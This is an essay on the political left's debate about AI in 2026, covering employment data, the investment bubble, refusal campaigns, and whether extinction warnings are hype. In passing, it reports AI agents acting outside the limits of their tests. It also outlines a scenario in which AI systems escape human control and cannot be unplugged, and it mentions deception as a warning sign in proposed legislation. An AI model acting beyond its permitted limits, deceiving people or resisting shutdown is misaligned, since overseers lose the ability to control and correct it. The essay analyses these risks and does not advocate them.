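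Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before AI use was widespread. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and blame rising interest rates. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The Danish revision found a similar decline among young workers, but firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving it.

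Other studies from 2026 also find changes in hiring without mass dismissals. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, while contract terminations were also falling. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, by Chandar and Klein Teeselink, used 154 million employment records from 41 countries and found that juniors became a smaller share of the workforce at companies that adopted AI, mostly because the number of senior employees there grew. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, by Fairlie and Wu, found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates that summer.

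Senior executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) do not seem especially taken in by AI advertising or ready to lay off all their staff. Nine in ten of the nearly 6,000 respondents, from four countries, reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years and to cut jobs by 0.7 per cent, whereas their employees expected it to add jobs.

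So the mass firing Doctorow describes does not appear in the data, and neither does the mass replacement some AI companies have promised. If AI is already reducing employment, it is probably doing so by leading employers to advertise fewer jobs for young people. Payroll records can't be used to test step 4, because they don't record whether a helpline gives good or bad advice.

### The bubble

In autumn 2025 *n+1* predicted that the AI bubble "will burst" and that the technology's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". The second prediction was wrong. Kagan-Kans notes that Gemini 3, GPT 5.1 and Opus 4.5 came out within weeks, and in 2026 the best AI agents went from completing almost none of a set of real freelance projects to completing about two in five.

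The other half had no date, so it could still come true. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, found that spending on data centres had climbed sharply and would probably climb further. Revenues at companies that make AI models had grown extremely fast. But most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, and its effect on national productivity seemed small.

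Kagan-Kans thinks that "spicy autocomplete", Doctorow's phrase, cannot account for the trillions invested. Bender and Hanna see the same trillions as evidence of how well the con is working. The size of the investment doesn't settle the disagreement, because it reflects what investors expect to earn, and a persuasive salesman can raise that expectation as easily as a good product can. Many British investors lost money on railway companies in the 1840s, even though the trains ran. Investors also put billions into cryptocurrencies, which Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who rejects the autocomplete view, described to Kagan-Kans as apparently "completely useless" for production.

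Revenue is better evidence, especially from repeat customers. Carollo and colleagues attribute the building boom to "current and expected future demand", and hype can directly inflate only the expected part. Even current customers may be buying because they fear falling behind, though, so it helps to measure what they produce. According to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, but national figures don't yet show a clear effect. One would expect this if executives were talking up AI for their shareholders, but also if the gains were real but still small. A crash would not settle the matter either, since many railway companies went bankrupt even though railways were useful.

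### If the hype were true

*Deconstructing AI Hype* (Chowdhary, Zhang and Green, October 2026) avoids the dispute about AI's capabilities. It defines hype as speculative, industry-led stories that present AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green object to what these stories do, whether or not they are accurate, whereas most critics object that the stories are inaccurate and want to teach people more about the technology.

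They call the result "entrenchment". Money and power concentrate in the AI industry, its products spread quickly through other sectors, and the public loses its say over where the technology is going. A hospital that believes AI is inevitable will sign a contract before its staff or patients have discussed whether they want one. The authors argue that better education wouldn't stop this, so opponents should attack the legitimacy of the people spreading hype and build collective power against them.

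This argument would still hold if AI became more capable. If next year's models could do every freelance project a client offered them, anyone who said they never would be able to would be proved wrong. But the industry would still have its power, and probably more of it, because employers could then carry out their threats. Blix and Glimmer make a similar point about surveillance. When the US State Department uses AI to search for foreign students whose visas it might cancel, a tool that flags the wrong people still frightens everyone else into silence, and a more accurate tool would not make the policy any better.

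The argument has drawbacks. It no longer supports the word "con", which implies that somebody is lying. It also allows a true statement to count as hype, so a researcher who correctly warns that AI will transform the economy could become a target for people trying to undermine hypers' legitimacy. What AI can do also still affects which tactics make sense. The Hollywood writers could strike because the studios needed them. Workers whom a machine could really replace would have less bargaining power, and might do better to demand a share of the profits or a guaranteed income.

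### Refusing AI

The camp advocates strategic refusal, which means declining to use, buy or accept AI systems, alone or through unions and local campaigns. The last chapter of *The AI Con* begins with how to recognise hype and ends with refusal. According to HASTAC's *CBR* (2026), Bender and Hanna write for readers including teachers revising their courses and workers under pressure to adopt new tools. Waging Nonviolence (2026), a publication for activists, makes a similar case in introducing a series called "Ten Reasons to Resist AI", arguing that companies buy Super Bowl advertisements to make giving in feel inevitable.

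*Resisting AI Solutionism through Workplace Collective Action* (Zheng, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes how librarians, academics, other staff and students at the University of Michigan have organised against AI since autumn 2024, at a time of budget cuts and fears for jobs. They held a public workshop to question whether the university had to use AI at all, and began working with other campus groups. Chowdhary and Zhang were among the organisers, and their later paper draws on this movement.

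Refusal has had its largest measurable effect on data centres. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* cites a count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in the whole of 2025. This count may overstate the effect on the industry, because a delayed project may still go ahead or move elsewhere. In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) judged that old power grids and slow connections threatened the building boom far more than protesters did.

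Critics complain that people who refuse AI don't say what they are for. Douthat sees the alternatives, including the socialist ones, as mostly "signalling without much of an agenda". Bracy, who shares many of the sceptics' aims, says that progressive accounts of AI leave out what it could be "if we do it right". In his left-wing case for AI, Sean Goedecke gives the example of people with poor sight or limited mobility, who already rely on voice controls that use language models. He describes disabled people trying to explain this in anti-AI forums while others, often not disabled, shout them down.

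The complaint is partly unfair. The writers knew what they wanted and got much of it in a contract, and Chowdhary, Zhang and Green want to pursue "alternative trajectories" for AI. Kagan-Kans cites Aaron Bastani as a rare left-winger with a hopeful vision, because his 2019 book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* imagined machines freeing people from work. But Aftermath points out that Bastani doesn't seem keen on generative AI either. Still, refusal works best against something specific, such as a planning application or a contract clause. It gives little help to a left-wing city council deciding whether to buy a translation system that works.

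### Is the left winning?

In February 2026 Kagan-Kans accused the left of reasoning about AI the way climate deniers reason about warming. Carbon dioxide warms the planet by absorbing infrared radiation, even though it makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere, which sounds like too little to matter. He thinks the phrase "it just predicts the next word" misleads people in the same way, because it describes how AI works in order to dismiss what it does. He expects the left to lose influence as a result, and cites a survey in which 44 per cent of Republican political consultants used AI daily for work, against 28 per cent of Democratic ones. Rutger Bregman made a similar accusation of denial that June.

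The comparison with climate denial is fair to the autocomplete argument but less fair to the sceptics' politics. Climate deniers mostly used doubt to prevent regulation, whereas most hype sceptics want more regulation of AI companies.

Merchant answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic, to successful campaigns against data centres and to popular proposals for AI laws in New York, Colorado and California. The public had also supported the striking writers and actors in 2023. He credited much of this to left-liberal criticism, but conceded that AI executives helped by telling everyone they meant to automate the world's jobs.

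Bracy found his reply persuasive but still mostly sided with the critics. She runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups working on AI policy in California, so she is unlikely to think the left has done nothing. But she attributes much of the left's success with the public to the industry's bad behaviour. She also thinks the left talks too much about governance and economics to people who are worried about their children and about what it means to be human. She argues that the left can't tell them a convincing story if it has already conceded that the technology isn't important.

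The polls support Merchant on the public mood. In October 2026 AP-NORC found that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. But the polls don't show that the left is responsible for that mood. According to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, fights over data centres in several states important to the 2026 midterms often cut across party lines. In Michigan the Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, supported construction while more than a dozen local governments passed moratoria.

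Opposition to a data centre does not always reflect a view of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* that 61 per cent of adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from February and March, though their broader views of AI had hardly changed.

A Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 found that 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Many of the people Merchant counts as won over therefore share a fear that Bender and Hanna regard as part of the sales pitch for AI.

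## The claim that extinction warnings are hype

Bender and Hanna call the language of p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios". The charge combines three arguments: that nobody has the data to calculate the probability of doom, that warnings of doom make the product look powerful, and that they draw attention away from present harms. Each argument could be right without the others, and even all three together would not show that AI can't cause a catastrophe.

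### Where the probabilities come from

No machine has ever wiped out the species that built it, so there is no past rate from which to calculate p(doom). Surveys don't solve this problem, because they measure only opinion. *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely's (2024) cover story for *Jacobin*, cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who replied saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Only about one in six of those invited had replied.

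A more careful method is to break the catastrophe into steps. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, people would be able to build AI systems that plan and act with great skill (65 per cent), would have strong incentives to do so (80), and would find it much harder to build safe ones than ones that merely look safe (40). He then estimated the chance that some of these systems would seek power over people (65), that they would end up disempowering humanity (40), and that this would be an existential catastrophe (95). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he could multiply them:

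0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

A critic can now say which step is wrong, which is impossible with a bare "5 per cent". But the result depends heavily on the six figures. Halving them all would give about 0.08 per cent, 64 times less, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Bender and Hanna are right that p(doom) looks more scientific than it is, but the lack of data doesn't favour a low number. Anyone who calls the scenario imaginary is in effect giving an estimate close to zero, with no better data for it. Doctorow, in his 2026 book on AI, instead attacks a particular step in the argument. He thinks adding chips and training data to a word-guessing program will no more produce a superintelligence than breeding horses will produce a locomotive. He may be right, but the progress of the past year has made it harder to be sure what such programs can't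 do.

Doctorow has also compared the case for worrying to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite prize makes even a tiny chance worth betting on. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who argues from a one-in-a-billion risk. But the philosopher David Chalmers told Lovely that a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI would be enough to worry about, and the comparison is a poor reply to him because governments and insurers plan for smaller chances than that.

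### Do warnings sell AI?

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Phillips (2026) explains in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that it means criticism that wildly exaggerates the power of a technology and so benefits the companies selling it. Bender and Hanna think extinction warnings do this for AI by making its builders look almost godlike.

Lovely's article contains some of the best evidence for this, although he rejects the conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky is famous for arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as humans at almost any intellectual task. Altman said that Yudkowsky had helped the AI company DeepMind get early funding and had been critical to the decision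 to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky didn't intend any of this, but a warning can be criti-hype even if the person giving it doesn't mean it to be.

The companies have also been more willing to discuss future dangers than to accept present rules. Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, but he also threatened to leave the European Union if its rules became too onerous. That November, he said current models were fine and did not need heavy regulation. In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, Lovely told Robinson there was "some truth" in the left's belief that executives talk about extinction to promote their products or put off regulation.

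But Altman softened his warnings during 2023, which counts against the claim that they were marketing. In January he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". By November, when OpenAI was far richer, he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct. The biggest companies didn't rush to advertise this way either. Nearly 700 people signed a statement that May calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Lovely found that most were academics. The heads of OpenAI and other leading AI labs signed, but no Meta executive did, and neither did anyone from Amazon, Apple or IBM. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Meta, agreed with the sceptics that the warnings were a distraction.

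Deborah Raji, who has worked with Bender and Hanna, offered Lovely a milder version of the claim. She suggested that if the technology giants have to be villains, they would rather be villains whose crimes are abstract and far in the future. Lovely found this much more plausible than the idea that the companies want the public to expect their products to kill people, and it also fits the lobbying better.

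Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres object to the ideology behind the warnings. In a 2024 paper, they trace both the race to build AGI and the fear of it to a group of utopian movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, which they regard as descended from twentieth-century eugenics.

Neither a sales motive nor an ugly ancestry makes a claim false. What a motive changes is how much a warning should count as evidence:

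odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

If an executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. A listener should then ignore the executive, but shouldn't treat the warning as evidence against the danger. To argue that the danger is less likely, the camp would have to show that people are more likely to warn when there is no danger, or that nobody without a motive is warning.

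### Present harms

The book's examples of present harm are serious. Robert Williams's arrest began with a search of 49 million photographs. The detectives admitted their mistake only when he held the picture of the thief next to his face. In February 2023 the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after software matched her to footage of a car thief who was not visibly pregnant. She began having contractions while the police held her for eleven hours. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, as are most of the people face-recognition software is known to have misidentified.

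Bender and Hanna also describe apps that "undress" a person in a photograph, which schoolboys can use to humiliate girls in their class. Their gravest case is the war in Gaza. In 2023 the Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to produce many more targets, including high-rise residential blocks where a single member of Hamas might live. A former officer said it enabled a "mass assassination factory".

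The camp had been making the distraction argument for some time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* quoted a passage from the letter that included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The letter's first footnote cited the parrots paper. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied within days. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as marking AI-generated media, but thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They wanted rules to make companies disclose their training data and stop exploiting workers. The following year Hanna and Bender wrote in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's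 Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that corporate labs were using "pseudoscientific research reports" to point regulators at imaginary scenarios.

In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worrying about an AI catastrophe makes people worry less about AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is strong evidence against the argument that extinction warnings distract ordinary readers from immediate harms.

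It is weaker evidence about politicians, who have limited time for hearings. Bender and Hanna cite Chuck Schumer asking for everyone's p(doom), but that forum was the eighth in a series and was specifically about doomsday scenarios. Earlier ones had covered work, elections and privacy. Money may be scarcer than attention. Raji told Lovely that the safety side has "way more money and power" than people who study present harms, and one estimate put the funds going to AI safety start-ups and non-profits in 2022 at $144 million. Lovely could find no comparable figure for the other side. Both sides have little money compared with the industry, as companies and other groups spent roughly $94 million on AI lobbying in the United States in the first three months of 2023 alone.

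The two causes also overlap. The organisation behind the pause letter had earlier gathered signatures, including those of LeCun and the left-wing linguist Noam Chomsky, for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Someone who objects to how the Gospel was used in Gaza has a good reason to support that ban, whatever they think of superintelligence.

### Lovely's objection

Garrison Lovely disagrees with the sceptics mostly about strategy. In 2024 he wrote that socialists were "ceding their seat at the table" by not seriously engaging with what future systems could do. He argued that if technologists are the only people willing to say that AI has improved dramatically and may become dangerous, politicians will listen mainly to them. He quoted Kristian Lum, a researcher in AI ethics, who had warned the year before that her field would lose credibility if it kept "pushing the snake oil narrative".

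By 2026 his argument had become more about labour than extinction. His newsletter, which shares the title of his book, Obsolete, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A small group of people with enormous resources is "attempting to render humanity obsolete" by building machines that supply labour itself.
2. They may succeed, since no earlier project has had so much money behind it.
3. If they did, owners would no longer need workers, and most people would lose their power along with their wages.
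4. The only adequate response is to stop them, and politicians won't do that unless enough people demand it.

Step 1 is easy to establish. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and Jacobin's reviewer also remarks on how candid the companies have been. Lovely disagrees with the hype sceptics on step 2. He thinks deep learning is incredible but "pointed at the wrong things by the wrong people for the wrong reasons", and he blames both sides for a stale argument over whether today's AI is a wildly useful tool or a generational scam. On step 4, he is encouraged by the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s, which he credits with turning Ronald Reagan towards arms control.

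His *Jacobin* story doesn't mention Bender or Hanna, and it summarises the parrots paper, by Gebru and "her coauthors", without disputing it. Hype sceptics may distrust him anyway because, as he discloses in the story, he once received a grant for unrelated journalism from a fund linked to effective altruism.

The campaigns against data centres suggest that people can fight an industry effectively without believing its promises, contrary to Lovely's claim that disbelief disarms the left. But what people believe does affect what they ask for. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* argues that the real risk to jobs is a bubble inflated by hype, and that policymakers should reject the story of mass replacement. On that view, they should protect people from the crash. If Lovely is right, there may be no crash, and a union that bargained only over the misuse of bad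 software would have no plan for software that works well.

His argument about labour doesn't establish the danger of extinction, since a machine could take everyone's job without physically harming anyone. But the argument gives people on the left a reason to oppose the same companies, whether or not they believe the extinction warnings.

### Wolves

In the weeks before Leigh Phillips wrote in *Jacobin* in September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had acted outside the limits of their tests. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent.

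Phillips admits that the sceptics have reasons to be wary. Silicon Valley had already oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and people had earlier predicted doom from overpopulation, the millennium bug and microscopic black holes. But he points out that there is a wolf at the end of the fable of the boy who cried wolf. False alarms make people slow to respond to a real one. They are a reason to check the evidence each time, and Phillips thinks that suspicion of criti-hype has become a substitute for checking.

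Some of these alarms are poor evidence of human gullibility. The millennium bug did little damage partly because programmers spent years fixing it. And people who survive a risk of extinction can always say "we're still here", however high the risk was.

Phillips also argues that many who warn about AI have nothing to sell. He names Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The odds calculation above requires this kind of testimony, but theirs concerns dangers other than extinction. Bailey, for example, warned about banks' computer systems. Phillips acknowledges the difference, and says that one can doubt extinction and still think AI far more dangerous than the sceptics allow. For extinction itself, better witnesses are people who gave something up to speak, such as Coxon, or Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who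 left a senior job at Google in 2023. Their sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere experts can be wrong, and Bender and Hanna already allow that some sellers of AI believe their own marketing.

The events of that September did not change the sceptics' minds. The British socialist writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and said that technology executives had been playing this "PR game" for more than a decade. The timescale slightly weakens his claim, since for much of that time they had no chatbot to promote. Yudkowsky told Lovely that before ChatGPT, people who took AI risk seriously got funny looks outside a few circles in Silicon Valley.

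Nathan J. Robinson asked a better question, which was how AI would kill literally everyone on earth. The usual answer, as Lovely reports it, begins with AI systems that can do AI research. Their owners run millions of copies, which design more capable successors. Those successors pursue some goal that people are in the way of, and kill them without malice, as an engineer building a dam might flood an anthill. By then nobody can unplug the systems, because too much of the economy depends on them. Robinson could fairly reply that this explains how people might lose control, but not how every last person would die. He offered a deadly virus as an absurd possibility, but it is one of the more plausible ones. In their earlier interview, he and Lovely had discussed the danger that AI might help a single malicious person make one.

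After the November elections, Bender and Hanna complained in the notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) that voters had rejected AI boosters and data centres, and that leading Democrats had responded by getting closer to the technology industry and to "'AI safety' grifters". The title refers to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill on building permits that critics consider a gift to data-centre companies. Some safety groups do have ties to technology money. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the field when Lovely wrote in 2024, drew on the fortune of a Facebook co-founder and had given OpenAI $30 million. But treating the industry and safety groups as one lobby lumps people who want to build data centres faster with people who want to halt the work done in them.

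Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. That day Bender said, in KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), that regulators should deal with "the real harms", such as those to workers, schools and health care. She feared that the new money would help the industry steer officials towards hypothetical dangers. Anthropic is the camp's best example. Its staff had been saying in public that AI might kill everyone, and investors bought the shares anyway. This shows that such talk doesn't scare investors off, but not that it attracts them.

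### A bill to ban superintelligence

The disagreement now extends to proposed legislation. On 23 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Work on the most advanced systems would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill did not yet have a number when it was unveiled, and Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

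Warning of extinction is a strange way to advertise AI. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, had told Lovely that fear of extinction was "a very anti-industry belief to have", because if the fear is justified the law should restrict the companies severely. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Several heads of AI companies had called for more government oversight, but Casar said, in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), that some in the industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Safety groups didn't unite behind the bill either. The head of one, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but asked for something "more measured".

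The socialist left is divided, as *Jacobin*'s coverage shows. *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) urged the magazine's readers to reject both hype and doom. Nine months later, *Jacobin* published Phillips's defence of Sanders's concerns.

A hype sceptic could support the bill's pause in building the largest systems, because it would ease the pressure on workers and on towns near data centres whether or not those systems are dangerous. The ban on superintelligence is harder for a sceptic to accept. The bill lists the capacity to deceive humans among the warning signs that would make a system illegal, but on Bender's account a language model has no intentions and so cannot deceive anyone. She would probably see the ban as outlawing something impossible while lending Congress's authority to the people who say they can build it.
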